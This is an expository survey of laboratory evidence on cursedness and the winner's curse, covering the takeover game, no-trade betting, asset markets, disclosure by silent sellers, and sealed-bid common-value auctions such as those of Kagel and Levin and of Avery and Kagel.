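A buyer who loves risk might reasonably offer 120 for the uncertain firm, so the test could have counted some deliberate risk-taking as a mistake. To check for this, the researchers also had all the subjects choose between pairs of gambles with the same payoffs as the two prices. In both groups about 70 percent never took the riskier gamble, and the difference between the versions was still 24 percentage points after the researchers controlled for these choices. Subjects who did take risky gambles were more likely than others to name prices that no attitude to risk could justify, such as a price between the two values.

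The five rounds with close values provide a second check, because the higher price was better for everyone in those rounds, however they felt about risk. In the certain version, 65 percent of subjects named the higher price in all five rounds, compared with 48 percent in the uncertain version. Even with two certain firms, which involved no gamble, about 16 percent of subjects named the higher price in some or all of the earlier rounds, where it lost money.

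### How much of the difficulty is uncertainty

Some people get the problem wrong even when there is nothing to infer and only one value to consider. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues asked another 428 people to name a price for a single firm whose value they knew. The best price is exactly that value, since a lower one buys nothing and a higher one wastes money. Only 62.6 percent named it in all of the last ten rounds.

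The share of successful subjects falls from 62.6 to 41.5 percent when a second value is added, and to 19.7 percent when the buyer also no longer knows which value is real. That uncertainty accounts for 21.8 points of the 42.9-point fall, or about half.

This fraction depends on the measure of success. It is 44 percent among subjects who never took a risky gamble. In their online appendices, the researchers also count people who made an occasional slip or offered slightly too much as successful, which raises the fraction to 54 to 56 percent. It was 40 to 43 percent when they repeated the comparison with people who had first practised on single firms of known value. It was about 70 percent in the main experiment when measured by the median subject's profits. The exact figure is less certain than the finding that not knowing which value is real makes the problem much harder.

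The effect also appears in a task that involves no buying. With six green boxes and four red ones, for example, subjects divide 100 tickets between the two colours, and the computer draws one ticket at random as their guess. In the uncertain version, the computer also picks one box, and the subject wins $10 if the guess matches its colour. In the certain version, the guess applies to all ten boxes and earns $1 for every match. In both versions the subject should make all 100 tickets green, but many people split them 60 to 40 to match the boxes. The share of subjects who consistently chose the best split was about ten percentage points higher in the certain version.

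### Why two real firms are easier to think about

Subjects in the main experiment also wrote advice for a future participant on the 20-and-120 problem. They earned money if that person picked their advice as the most helpful and then made a profit. The problem has four possible outcomes, one for each combination of the two sensible prices and the two values. In the certain version, 53 percent of subjects mentioned all four, compared with 27 percent in the uncertain version. Only three of the 188 subjects in the uncertain version worked out the payoffs of both prices.

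Subjects who mentioned all four outcomes were much more likely to have named the best prices themselves. Controlling for whether subjects mentioned all four shrank the gap between the versions by more than half, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may leave things out of their advice to keep it simple, and those who understood the problem for some other reason would also describe it more fully.

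Some subjects wrote only about the large gain from buying the firm worth 120. Over 60 percent of them had offered the higher price at least some of the time in the uncertain version. Yet when the same people saw the two prices as gambles with the payoffs spelled out, over 60 percent chose the safer one, so their offers evidently did not reflect a stable preference for risk.

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues suggest a reason why certainty helps. Someone who offers 120 for two firms of known value will own both, so she has to include the loss on the cheaper one when she works out her profit. With one firm of uncertain value, she can imagine that it is worth 120 and calculate the gain without considering the lower value. They also suggest that some people may act as if a high offer made a high value more likely.

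Advice helped much only in the certain version, where both firms were real. Of the 40 people who read five pieces of advice before playing that version, 73 percent made the best offers throughout. In the uncertain version, 24 percent of 41 people did so, little better than without advice, although almost all of them had read advice that covered the four outcomes. The researchers treat this comparison as tentative because the advice differed between the versions. Still, the result resembles what Casari and colleagues found in groups, where members who understood the takeover game often failed to persuade the others.

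### What carries over to people

Part of what looks like neglect of other people's information is therefore a general difficulty with contingent thinking. People overbid for cards even when there is no seller, and they do better when someone lists the outcomes or when all the possible values occur for certain. Overpaying an informed seller is therefore not enough to show that a buyer has misunderstood the seller.

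Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that uncertainty explains about half of the difficulty, but this does not mean that it explains half of cursedness. A fully cursed buyer would have named the best price in every round of their experiment. With values of 20 and 120, for instance, she would think any firm she bought was worth 105 to her on average, so she would expect to earn 42.5 from a price of 20 and to lose 15 from a price of 120, before any doubling of payoffs. The experiment measures how hard people find it to consider several possible outcomes, and provides little evidence about how well they infer a seller's information from her agreement. The card games also do not rule out mistaken beliefs about people, which could add to the error when there is a real seller.

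Bidders for cards and firms had to choose before they knew whether their bid would succeed, so the results also don't show what people do after seeing another person act. If the error came entirely from failing to consider unseen events, it should disappear when people have observed the action.

The mistake persisted in Louis's experiment with barrels of apples. Subjects who had drawn a good apple rejected the barrel 31 percent of the time when they chose at the same time as the computer. That figure rose to only 60 percent when they had already seen the computer reject the barrel, even though the computer's rejection proved that the barrel was bad.

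## Bets, asset trades and sellers who stay silent

In the takeover game, only the seller has private information. When two people bet or trade shares, each may know something the other does not, so each should ask why the other is willing to deal.

Suppose Ann offers to sell Bob a share that is worth the same to both of them. Neither needs cash or wants to reduce risk, and they agreed on the share's value before either heard any news. Ann can gain only what Bob loses, so her offer suggests that her news is bad, and Bob should lower his estimate. If he still wants to buy, his news is probably good, and Ann should reconsider selling. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know that everyone involved is rational, will not trade just because they have different information. This no-trade theorem is hard to reconcile with real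 markets. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2013), in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, cite an estimate that stock-market investors turned over their combined holdings more than twice in 2007. Few economists think that the need for cash or protection against risk explains so much trading.

### A deal that can only lose

Eyster and Rabin use an example with three equally likely states to show how cursedness leads to trade. Ann pays Bob 1 in state 1 and a smaller amount, ε, in state 2. In state 3, Bob pays Ann 1. The deal goes ahead only if both accept. Ann learns whether the state is 1, Bob learns whether it is 3, and neither learns anything else.

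Ann refuses in state 1, when she knows she would have to pay, and Bob refuses in state 3 for the same reason. In states 1 and 2 Bob can only gain, so he accepts. If Ann knows only that the state is 2 or 3, she would either lose ε or gain 1, which looks attractive on average. But Bob refuses in state 3, so the deal can go ahead only in state 2, where she loses ε.

From Ann's point of view, Bob accepts half the time. If she is cursed to degree χ, she gives state 3 a probability of χ/2 after he accepts, when it should be zero. She therefore expects to gain

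χ/2 − (1 − χ/2) × ε

from a completed deal, and she accepts if ε is less than χ/(2 − χ). (At exactly that value she is indifferent.) A half-cursed Ann accepts a deal that costs her anything up to a third, and a fully cursed Ann accepts one that costs her anything up to 1. Before she learned anything she would have turned the deal down, because it loses her ε/3 on average. Overconfidence can't explain her mistake, since her information is exact and she has no way to overrate its accuracy.

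Eyster and Rabin also prove that trade between cursed people can be very likely but never common knowledge. Trade is common knowledge if both people know it will happen, both know that both know, and so on. If both sides accepted regardless of what they knew, their acceptance would carry no information, and a cursed trader would have nothing to overlook. Theories in which traders start out with different beliefs allow trade to be common knowledge.

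### Bets that unravel

Sonsino and colleagues (2002) introduced a betting game that requires more steps of reasoning. Søvik (2009) ran the version below, which Cohen and Li analyse. The four states are equally likely. If both players bet, they receive the payoffs in the table. Otherwise, each receives 1.

| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
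| Player 2's payoff | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |
| What player 1 knows | A or B | A or B | C or D | C or D |
| What player 2 knows | A | B or C | B or C | D |

Almost everyone has an apparent reason to bet. Player 1's payoffs average 2 whichever pair of states he faces. Player 2's average 4 when she knows that the state is B or C, and she is sure of 16 in state D. Only in state A does she know that she would lose. But her refusal there starts a chain:

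1. In state A, player 2 declines.
2. When player 1 knows that the state is A or B, his bet can therefore take effect only in B, where he loses 28, so he declines.
3. When player 2 knows that the state is B or C, her bet can take effect only in C, where she loses 20, so she declines.
4. When player 1 knows that the state is C or D, his bet can take effect only in D, where he loses 16, so he declines.

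Player 2 would still like to bet in state D, but nobody will bet against her.

A substantial share of Søvik's subjects bet in the three situations where steps 2 to 4 imply that they should decline. They bet least when they knew that the state was A or B, and their betting rate in that situation halved in later rounds. Cohen and Li show that the cursed model also predicts the least betting there. A χ of 7/8 is enough to make betting the better choice for someone who knows that the state is B or C, or C or D, but someone who knows that it is A or B needs a χ of 29/30.

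These values are very high. If player 2 bets whenever she knows that the state is B or C, a half-cursed player 1 who knows that it is A or B expects to lose 13 from a completed bet, and declines. A simpler account could also explain the observed order: people can follow the chain of reasoning for only a step or two, and the player who knows that the state is A or B has the fewest steps to work through. Some of the bets may also have been sensible given other people's mistakes. If player 1 bet in every state, a player 2 who knew that the state was B or C would gain 4 on average by betting too.

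A taste for risk does not seem to be the main cause. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) offered subjects who declined to bet a gamble instead of a sure payment, and still saw a lot of betting. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, review all three studies and note that subjects learned surprisingly little over many rounds.

### Which payoffs people look at

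In the earlier betting games, the equilibrium choice for nearly everyone was to decline, so almost any mistake looked like a liking for bets. Subjects might also have bet because they doubted that anyone would design an experiment in which they were supposed to do nothing. Brocas and colleagues therefore designed games in which the equilibrium choice was sometimes to bet and sometimes to decline. Subjects made both kinds of mistake, with no systematic difference between them.

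The researchers also recorded which payoffs subjects looked at. Each payoff was hidden behind a box on the screen, and subjects could see it only while they held down the mouse button over the box. In the main sessions, 58 people at Caltech and UCLA played 40 rounds with changing partners. After each round they learned the state, their partner's choice and their own payoff.

There were three states. Player 1 learned only whether the state was C, and player 2 learned only whether it was A. A player who knew the state just had to compare one payoff with the sure payment, and subjects got this right at least 96 percent of the time.

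In a simple strategic decision, player 1 knew that the state was A or B and had to work out whether player 2 would bet in state A, so he needed to look at her payoff there. In a complex one, player 2 knew that the state was B or C and had to predict whether player 1 would bet if he knew that it was A or B. His choice depended on whether she would bet in state A, so she had to look up her own payoff in that state, even though she knew it had not occurred. Players would seldom look up such a payoff otherwise, so doing so is a good sign that they are reasoning about the other player.

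Brocas and colleagues excluded decisions in which people could find the equilibrium choice just by averaging their own payoffs. In the remaining simple decisions, Caltech subjects made the equilibrium choice 63 percent of the time and UCLA subjects 48 percent. In the complex decisions, the rates were 27 and 22 percent. Subjects who opened all the boxes they needed were two to five times as likely to make the equilibrium choice as those who didn't, but even they made it only about a third of the time in complex decisions.

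A statistical procedure sorted the subjects into four groups by what they looked at and what they chose.

| Group | Subjects | Opened all needed boxes, simple | Opened all needed boxes, complex | Opened them and chose the equilibrium action, simple | Opened them and chose the equilibrium action, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 100% | 85% | 95% | 58% |
| 2 | 12 | 96% | 92% | 73% | 21% |
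| 3 | 18 | 95% | 59% | 57% | 15% |
| 4 | 21 | 61% | 24% | 18% | 4% |

In complex decisions, people in group 1 looked at their own impossible payoff for 1.7 seconds on average, and people in group 4 for less than 0.2 seconds. Brocas and colleagues match groups 4, 3 and 1 roughly to one-, two- and three-step reasoners in the level-k model. A one-step reasoner assumes that others bet at random, so she averages her own payoffs and doesn't need to look at anyone else's.

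A fully cursed player would also need only her own payoffs. The mouse-tracking data show that more than a third of subjects often ignored information they needed about the other player, but they therefore don't show which of the two models describes these subjects better. Group 2, by contrast, looked at the right payoffs but still drew the wrong conclusion when the decision was complex.

Another 40 people who could see every payoff made similar choices, so the effort of opening boxes does not explain the mistakes. Twenty people who played for five times as much money, earning about $100 on average, did not look at more of the payoffs they needed or make better choices.

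The equilibrium choice earned the most in simple decisions, but in complex ones so many people departed from equilibrium that departing from it usually earned more. Group 1 earned no more in complex decisions than people choosing at random would have, and group 2 earned the most overall. The 22 and 27 percent figures therefore overstate how much money people lost through poor reasoning. Brocas and colleagues suspect that group 2 was lucky rather than shrewd, since its members did not improve with practice and earned less than group 1 in the simple decisions.

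In 2009 Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey studied a related problem in which two sides with private information can fight or compromise. A willingness to compromise is a sign of weakness, so each side should be wary when the other wants to settle. Brocas and colleagues report that people's behavior in this game varied but did not fall into distinct groups, and that a model combining cursedness with random error fitted best. In 2011 Carrillo and Palfrey tested simple asset markets in which theory predicts no trade, and people traded there as well.

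### Which error makes people trade

People might make a losing trade because they ignore what the other side's willingness to trade reveals, a mistake called cursedness, but other mistakes lead to the same trade. In *Why do people violate no-trade theorems?*, Magnani (2023) lists two alongside cursedness: relative overconfidence, which is thinking that one's own information is better than the other person's, and signal attachment, which is giving one's own signal too much weight. Magnani and Oprea (2026) also consider random error in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*.

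In one experiment, two people each hold an object of unknown value, one red and one blue. Each object is worth the same no matter which of them holds it. Each person sees an imperfect signal about her own object and decides whether to swap, at a small cost. The swap goes ahead only if both agree.

Someone with a bad signal may want to swap objects, but the other person has reason to swap only if her own signal is bad too. The two objects are then equally promising, and the cost of swapping is wasted. Even so, 66 percent of subjects chose to trade.

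Subjects also made a decision for every possible combination of the two signals. Someone who knows both signals learns nothing more from the other person's willingness to trade. If she still pays to swap one object with a bad signal for another, she is either giving her own signal too much weight or choosing carelessly. In cases where only random error could explain a trade, 10 to 20 percent of subjects traded.

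Magnani and Oprea compare these decisions and estimate that 33 to 54 percent of subjects ignored what the other person's willingness to trade implied. About 33 percent chose imprecisely, and 14 to 32 percent gave too much weight to their own signal. Many made more than one of these mistakes.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much trade each mistake would cause by itself. Ignoring the other person's information could lead everyone to trade, random error could lead about half to trade, and overweighting one's own signal would not sustain any trade. But removing just one of the three would hardly reduce trading. Ignoring the other person's information was the most common and most powerful cause, but people who overcame it might still trade for other reasons.

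Overconfidence did not explain the trading. In a second version of the experiment, the accuracy of a person's signal depended on her score in an intelligence test. Trading rose, as it would if people overrated their own ability, but the rise was unrelated to how subjects said they compared with their partners. Magnani and Oprea suggest that people pay more attention to a signal they have earned. A low opinion of their partners' intelligence did not explain the trading either, since leaving out the subjects who held one barely changed the results. People who did best on cognitive tests traded more, which may mean that some subjects were saving themselves the effort of thinking the problem through.

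### Prices seen and prices imagined

In larger markets, traders learn about one another's information mainly through prices. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. An informed trader has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and her orders push the price to 60 if the signal is good and to 40 if it is bad. Other traders should then buy at 60, because the share is worth 70 on average, and sell at 40, because it is worth only 30 on average.

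Someone who ignores what the price reveals thinks the share is worth 50 in both cases. She sells at 60 and buys at 40, and loses 10 on average each time. A trader cursed to degree χ values the share at 70 − 20χ when the price is 60, so she buys only if χ is below ½.

A trader's best choice at a given price is the same whether she sees the price before deciding or has to say in advance what she would do at each price. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), in *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, tested whether people's actual choices differ between the two cases. In one type of market, traders submitted orders that depended on the price before they knew it. In the other, they saw the price first.

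Traders who had to imagine the price neglected the information it would contain. In the 2015 version of their paper, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker describe these traders as reacting only to their private information. Traders who saw the price before deciding responded to it roughly as much as they should have. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the experiment. Even when traders saw the price, about a fifth of the relevant trades were consistent with ignoring it, although that figure would also include careless choices.

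Cohen and Li's sequential model predicts this difference, but cursed equilibrium does not. In their model, Ann would decline the losing deal if she saw Bob accept before she answered.

The result also matters for theories of financial markets. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos model "cursed" investors, who see the price but ignore what it reveals about other people's information. These investors trade a great deal, and prices respond too slowly to private news, which creates momentum, meaning that a rise tends to be followed by another rise. Total trading grows without limit as the number of cursed investors grows. If investors are overconfident instead, total trading levels off, because each investor in a large market understands that the price combines so many people's information that her own adds little.

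But the traders who saw the price in Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's experiment did not ignore it, so the model may better describe people who place orders in advance. According to a summary of the research in the UCLA Anderson Review, most real markets lie between the two formats. Past and current prices are often available, but small investors who trade more slowly than others may have to place an order without knowing what price they will get.

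Experience in a market can also reduce trading. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) gave subjects clues about an asset's value and asked them to name prices at which they would buy and sell. Subjects did not work out by reasoning alone that they should avoid trading, but they came closer to avoiding it as they saw what happened in the market. People in the betting games also saw their results but learned much less.

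### What a seller's silence reveals

Buyers can also learn from a seller's silence about the value of her goods. Suppose sellers can reveal an object's value or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers assume that an undisclosed object is average, every seller with an above-average object does better by revealing its value. The objects that remain hidden are then worth less on average, so the sellers with the best of them should reveal as well. This continues until only the sellers with the worst objects have nothing to gain by revealing. Buyers should therefore assume that a hidden object has the lowest possible value.

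Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey tested this in 1989, and Eyster and Rabin reanalysed the data. Four sellers each had an object worth a whole number of cents from 1 to 125, each equally likely, and chose whether to reveal its value. The object was worth the same to all four bidders, who then made sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid her bid.

Cursed bidders give sellers a reason to stay silent. They act as if some sellers of valuable objects hide them too, so they overestimate what a hidden object is worth. In the cursed equilibrium, sellers hide any object worth less than

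(125χ + 1)/(1 + χ).

This cutoff is 63, the average value of all the objects, when bidders are fully cursed. It is about 42 when they are half-cursed and 1, the lowest possible value, when they are not cursed at all (χ = 0).

Sellers hid the values of 85 of the 240 objects. These objects were worth 31 cents on average, but the average winning bid was 39 cents. When sellers revealed the value, the winning bid was always close to it, so bidders did not overpay for everything. Among subjects who had already played more than ten times, sellers hid the values of 32 of 120 objects. These were worth 23 cents on average and sold for 27, so experience reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

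Sellers also made mistakes. Hidden objects sold for about 39, so sellers should have hidden only objects worth less than that. The average hidden object would then have been worth about 20. The actual average was 31, which suggests that sellers expected bidders to be even more easily misled than they were.

Cursedness does not account for all the overbidding. When Eyster and Rabin estimated χ for each of the 12 bidders, about half were close to fully cursed, but the others bid more than even full cursedness could explain. People also tend to bid too much in auctions of this kind when they know exactly what the object is worth to them, so some of the overbidding probably has nothing to do with what they infer from silence. Still, the bidders knew before bidding which sellers had stayed silent, so the overbidding can't be due only to a failure to imagine something they had not yet seen.

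Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) later tested disclosure with one sender and one receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses compared with the truth.

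## Sealed bids for an object of unknown common value

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows how much. Each has her own estimate, and the winner usually has one of the highest. Winning is therefore evidence of a lower value, as buying was in the takeover game. In an open ascending auction, bidders can watch their rivals drop out, but with sealed bids they have to allow for this evidence before they know whether they have won.

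### Jars of coins

Before publishing the takeover game, Bazerman and Samuelson described auctions with 419 MBA students at Boston University in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983). The students bid on four lots: 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips worth four cents each, and 400 small paper clips worth two cents each. Each lot was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. The highest bidder paid her bid and received the lot's value in cash. Students also estimated each lot's value, and the closest estimate won $2.

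The students' estimates averaged $5.13, well below the true value, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01.

Suppose three people estimate that a jar worth $8 contains $6, $8 and $10, so that their average is right. If each bids a dollar less than her estimate, the person who guessed $10 wins, pays $9 and loses a dollar. Even if estimates are correct on average, the highest usually comes from someone who has guessed too high, and this error tends to be larger when there are more bidders. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, used this reasoning in 1971 to explain poor returns on offshore oil leases. Thaler quotes their remark that a manager whose company wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill".

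Bazerman and Samuelson told the students how many people were in their auction, from 4 to 26, and found that this number had no significant effect on individual bids. They calculated the average winning bid over all the groups of a given size that each class could supply, without forming actual groups. A few extravagant bids could therefore affect many of these hypothetical auctions, and Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, note that the average was sensitive to a handful of grossly inflated bids. The students also had no earlier auctions to learn from, and the researchers could not control what each student knew about the jars.

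### An auction with known odds

Instead of using jars, Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, picked the object's value at random from a known range and gave each bidder a private signal. The signal was equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width *a* centred on the value. If *a* is $36 and the object is worth $100, for example, signals lie between $82 and $118. Bidders knew *a* but not the value. The auction was first-price, so the highest bidder won and paid her own bid. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids and signals, the true value and the winner's profit.

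A bidder whose signal is 100 knows that the object is worth between 82 and 118, and 100 on average. If she has the highest of *n* signals, however, her signal is too high on average by

(a/2) × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With *a* = 36, this comes to 9 with three bidders, 10.8 with four and 12.9 with six.

She also has to leave herself a profit. Suppose every bidder subtracts the same amount from her signal, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them raises her bid by a small amount *d*, she pays *d* more in the auctions she would have won anyway, which costs her *d*/n on average, but her chance of winning rises by *d*/a. The cost and the benefit balance when her profit on each extra win is a/n.

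A fully cursed bidder thinks that any object she wins is worth her signal, *x*, on average. She subtracts the profit and bids x − a/n. A bidder in the standard equilibrium recognises that a slightly higher bid adds only wins in which she narrowly beats her closest rival and all the other signals are lower still. In those auctions, the object is worth x − a/2 + a/n on average. She subtracts the same profit and bids x − a/2. (Both formulas leave out a small term that matters only for signals near the ends of the range of values.) For a bidder cursed to degree χ, the bid is

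x − a/2 + χ × a × (n − 2)/(2n).

With *a* = 36, the standard bid is the signal minus 18, however many bidders there are. With more rivals, the winner's signal tends to overestimate the value by more, but competition also forces bidders to accept a smaller profit, and the two effects cancel out. The fully cursed bidder responds only to the competition. She bids 12 below her signal with three bidders, 9 below with four and 6 below with six. The highest signal exceeds the value by an average of 9 with three bidders, 10.8 with four and 12.9 with six, so the cursed winner gains 3 on average with three bidders, loses 1.8 with four and loses 6.9 with six.

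### Profits in small and large groups

Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from Kagel and Levin's data. The table compares observed profits, in dollars per auction, with the two predictions for *a* = 36.

| Bidders | Standard prediction | Fully cursed prediction | Observed profit | Estimated χ | Number of bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 4.62 | 1.59 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.2 | −1.8 | 4.15 | 0.41 | 120 |
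| 5 | 6.0 | −4.8 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 6 | 5.1 | −6.9 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 60 |
| 7 | 4.5 | −8.4 | −1.37 | 0.70 | 77 |

Observed profits lie between the two predictions for every group size, though some of the profit figures come from only a few auctions and depend heavily on the signals drawn. Across all the signal widths Kagel and Levin used, estimates of χ for four or more bidders range from about 0.4 to 0.9.

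With three bidders, all the estimates of χ are above 1, so people bid more than full cursedness predicts. The estimates do not account for people's general tendency to overbid in first-price auctions, which distorts χ most in small groups. With three bidders and *a* = 36, the standard and fully cursed bids are only $6 apart, so an extra $3 on every bid adds 0.5 to χ, compared with less than 0.25 with seven bidders, where the two bids are about $13 apart.

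All the bidders in this experiment had taken part in at least one earlier common-value auction experiment. Across all signal widths, winners in groups of three or four earned $4.32 on average, while standard bidding would have earned them $7.48. When the same people bid in groups of six or seven, winners lost $0.54 on average, while standard bidding would have earned them $4.82. The share of winning bids high enough to lose money on average for a bidder with the highest signal rose from 19 percent in the smaller groups to 54 percent in the larger ones.

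Kagel and Levin concluded that bidders had learned to cope with small groups but could not transfer what they had learned to larger ones. Eyster and Rabin show that profits would fall as groups grew even if people made exactly the same error in every group. With *a* = 36, half-cursed winners gain an average of $2.70 with four bidders, but lose $0.86 with six and $1.93 with seven. Estimated cursedness also shows no clear rise with group size, averaging 0.51, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.54 across signal widths for four, five, six and seven bidders.

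Kagel and Levin also ran auctions in which they announced the lowest signal to everyone before the bidding. In theory this should increase the seller's revenue. In the standard equilibrium, each bidder bids as if her own signal were the highest. This is false for most bidders, who learn from the announcement that the object is probably worth more than they had assumed. They raise their bids, which forces the bidder with the highest signal to raise hers too. But if the likely winner has overestimated the value, she may bid less after hearing the lowest signal.

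With three or four bidders, the announcement increased revenue, but by only 38 percent of the predicted amount. With six or seven, revenue fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. Enjoyment of winning would not explain this fall. A bidder who would pay extra to win, but who understood what winning implied about the object's value, should still have raised her bid after the announcement, on average.

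*Cursed Equilibrium Revisited* (Christensen, 2008) repeated the design with 32 inexperienced economics students at the University of Bergen, who did worse. Each student bid in 20 auctions with four bidders and 20 with eight, and *a* was 50 kroner. To break even on average, a bidder with the highest signal has to bid 15 kroner below it when there are four bidders and about 20 below it when there are eight. On average, the students bid only 5.42 kroner below their signals, and winners lost 5.30 kroner per auction.

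The average χ in Christensen's two sessions was 1.47 and 1.60 with four bidders, and 1.06 and 1.20 with eight. A fully cursed bidder would have bid 12.50 below her signal in groups of four and 6.25 below it in groups of eight, but the students' bids changed little with group size. Christensen therefore proposes a different scale, on which the most naive bidder bids her signal. Most students fall within its limits, and their average positions on it vary less with group size than χ does. The scale measures how much people reduce their bids but does not explain why they reduce them so little.

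### When each bidder knows half the value

In Kagel and Levin's design, a bidder might overestimate how accurate her signal is. Avery and Kagel (1997), in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, studied auctions that ruled this out. Each of two bidders saw a number between 1 and 4, with every value equally likely, and the object was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won but paid the other person's bid (a second-price auction).

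A bidder in this format does not pay her own bid, so it affects only whether she wins. To choose it, she should ask what the object is worth when she and her rival are exactly tied. If both follow the same rule, they tie when they have the same signal, *x*, and the object is worth 2x, so she should bid 2x. A fully cursed bidder thinks that her rival's number is 2.5 on average whether she wins or not, and bids x + 2.5. In general, the cursed bid is

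(2 − χ) × x + 2.5 × χ.

A fully cursed bidder bids too high when her signal is low and too low when it is high. With a signal of 1 she bids 3.5 instead of 2, and with a signal of 4 she bids 6.5 instead of 8. If both bidders are fully cursed, the winner pays her rival's signal plus 2.5 and receives the sum of the two signals. Her profit is therefore her own signal minus 2.5, so she loses money whenever her signal is below 2.5. She earns 0.50 on average, half of what she would earn if both bidders followed the standard rule.

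Avery and Kagel's subjects were mostly economics undergraduates. After seven practice auctions, the line that best fitted their bids was 2.95 + 1.00x. Its slope is the one full cursedness predicts, but its intercept is slightly too high. Some people bid more than x + 4, the most the object could be worth. Among people who had taken part in 25 earlier auctions, the line was 2.02 + 1.31x, with a slope about a third of the way from the fully cursed value of 1 to the standard value of 2. Eyster and Rabin, who also allowed for other bidders' mistakes, estimate χ at 1.48 for the inexperienced group and 0.63 for the experienced one.

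This pattern rules out many of the explanations that would work for other auctions. Bidders could not be overconfident about their signals, because each knew her half of the value exactly. Neither risk aversion nor beliefs about how the signals are distributed can explain the pattern, because the standard bid is 2x regardless of both. A taste for winning would raise all bids, but people with high signals bid too little. Random errors would put bids on both sides of the most profitable bid at each signal, but bids were mostly above it for low signals and mostly below it for high ones.

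Eyster and Rabin note that people in experiments often avoid extreme choices, which would explain the bids equally well. The possible values of the object ran from 2 to 8, and a pull towards the middle of that range would raise the bids of people with low signals and lower the bids of people with high ones, just as cursedness does. It would not explain Kagel and Levin's auctions, in which people tended to bid too much whether their signals were high or low.

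A taste for gambling or a fear of losing could still affect bids in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid. Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, dealt with this by making the object worth the average of two bidders' signals, each between $0 and $9.99. A bidder who dislikes risk values an uncertain prize less, which lowers her bid, but she is also keener to avoid losing the auction, which raises it. In this design the two effects cancel exactly, so the standard bid is half the bidder's signal whether or not she dislikes risk.

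The 24 subjects bid more than that at almost every signal. Their bids followed a line of about $2.01 plus 0.36 times the signal, falling by about three cents a round. Risk-neutral naive bidders, who ignore what winning implies about the object's value, would bid $2.50 plus 0.25 times the signal. Risk aversion makes the naive bidders' line steeper, and a moderate amount is enough to produce the observed slope. Holt and Sherman measured the same subjects' risk aversion in a separate auction for prizes of known value and found about as much as this explanation requires. Risk aversion therefore helps explain how naive people bid, but it cannot explain the overbidding by itself.

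Some overbidding remains unexplained even in auctions as simple as these. In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro also tested pairs of bidders. Each bidder privately knew some parts of the value, both knew other parts, and neither knew the rest. Bidders overbid beyond the usual winner's curse in all the auctions, and the cursed and level-k models explained only some features of this overbidding.

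### Losses that bidders might not have to pay

Experimenters cannot easily collect large losses from their subjects. Kagel and Levin gave bidders some money to start with and removed anyone who lost it all. Robert Hansen and John Lott objected in 1991 that overbidding could be sensible under these rules. A bidder with $2 left who overpays by $10 loses only the $2, but she keeps the whole profit if the object is worth more than she paid.

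Kagel and Levin replied that bidders had too much to lose for limited liability to matter. They simulated auctions with four and seven bidders in which signals could be up to $30 too high or too low, and found that a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable. Of their 50 bidders, 48 always had at least that much. Limited liability should also encourage overbidding most in small groups, where a higher bid is more likely to win, but bidders were more aggressive in large ones.

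Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, tested the objection directly with Caltech undergraduates. The subjects agreed to work off any losses at $10 an hour. They also earned money in other auctions at the same time, so few were likely to run out of money. Only one had to work off a loss, taking about an hour to repay $8.

Lind and Plott also ran auctions in which nobody could go bankrupt. Seven people each owned an object of the same unknown value and named a price for it. The person who asked the least sold her object at that price, and the others kept theirs and received its value. A seller who asked too little still made money, but less than she would have made by keeping the object. The winner tends to be the person who most underestimated the value.

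Winners lost an average of $1.67 and $3.60 per auction in the two experiments with buyers, when standard bidding would have earned them $11.13 and $8.85. In two of the three selling experiments, sellers who won also did worse than if they had kept the object. In the third, some people tried to collude by asking high prices. The selling experiments involved only a few cents per auction, so the experiments with buyers are better evidence. Limited liability is unlikely to explain these losses.

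Lind and Plott were puzzled that the standard equilibrium described the bids better than any of the three naive models they tried, because it predicts no average losses and their winners lost money. Kagel and Levin suggest that people allow for the bad news in winning, but not enough. The bids support this explanation. With seven bidders and signals up to $30 too high or too low, the standard bid is $30 below the signal and the fully cursed bid is about $8.60 below it. On average, Lind and Plott's buyers bid about $23 below their signals, which is closer to the standard bid and corresponds to a χ of about one third. But the highest of seven signals is too high by $22.50 on average, so a winner who bid like the average buyer would barely break even. Winners also tend to have reduced their bids by less than average, so they lose money.

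### Learning or dropping out

Beginners lose a lot of money in these auctions. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) ran 11 experiments with inexperienced bidders, reported in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*. In the first nine auctions, winners lost $2.57 on average, when standard bidding would have earned them $1.90. Eventually, 41 percent of the subjects went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread among the subjects, and 59 percent of all bids were too high to be profitable on average for someone with the highest signal.

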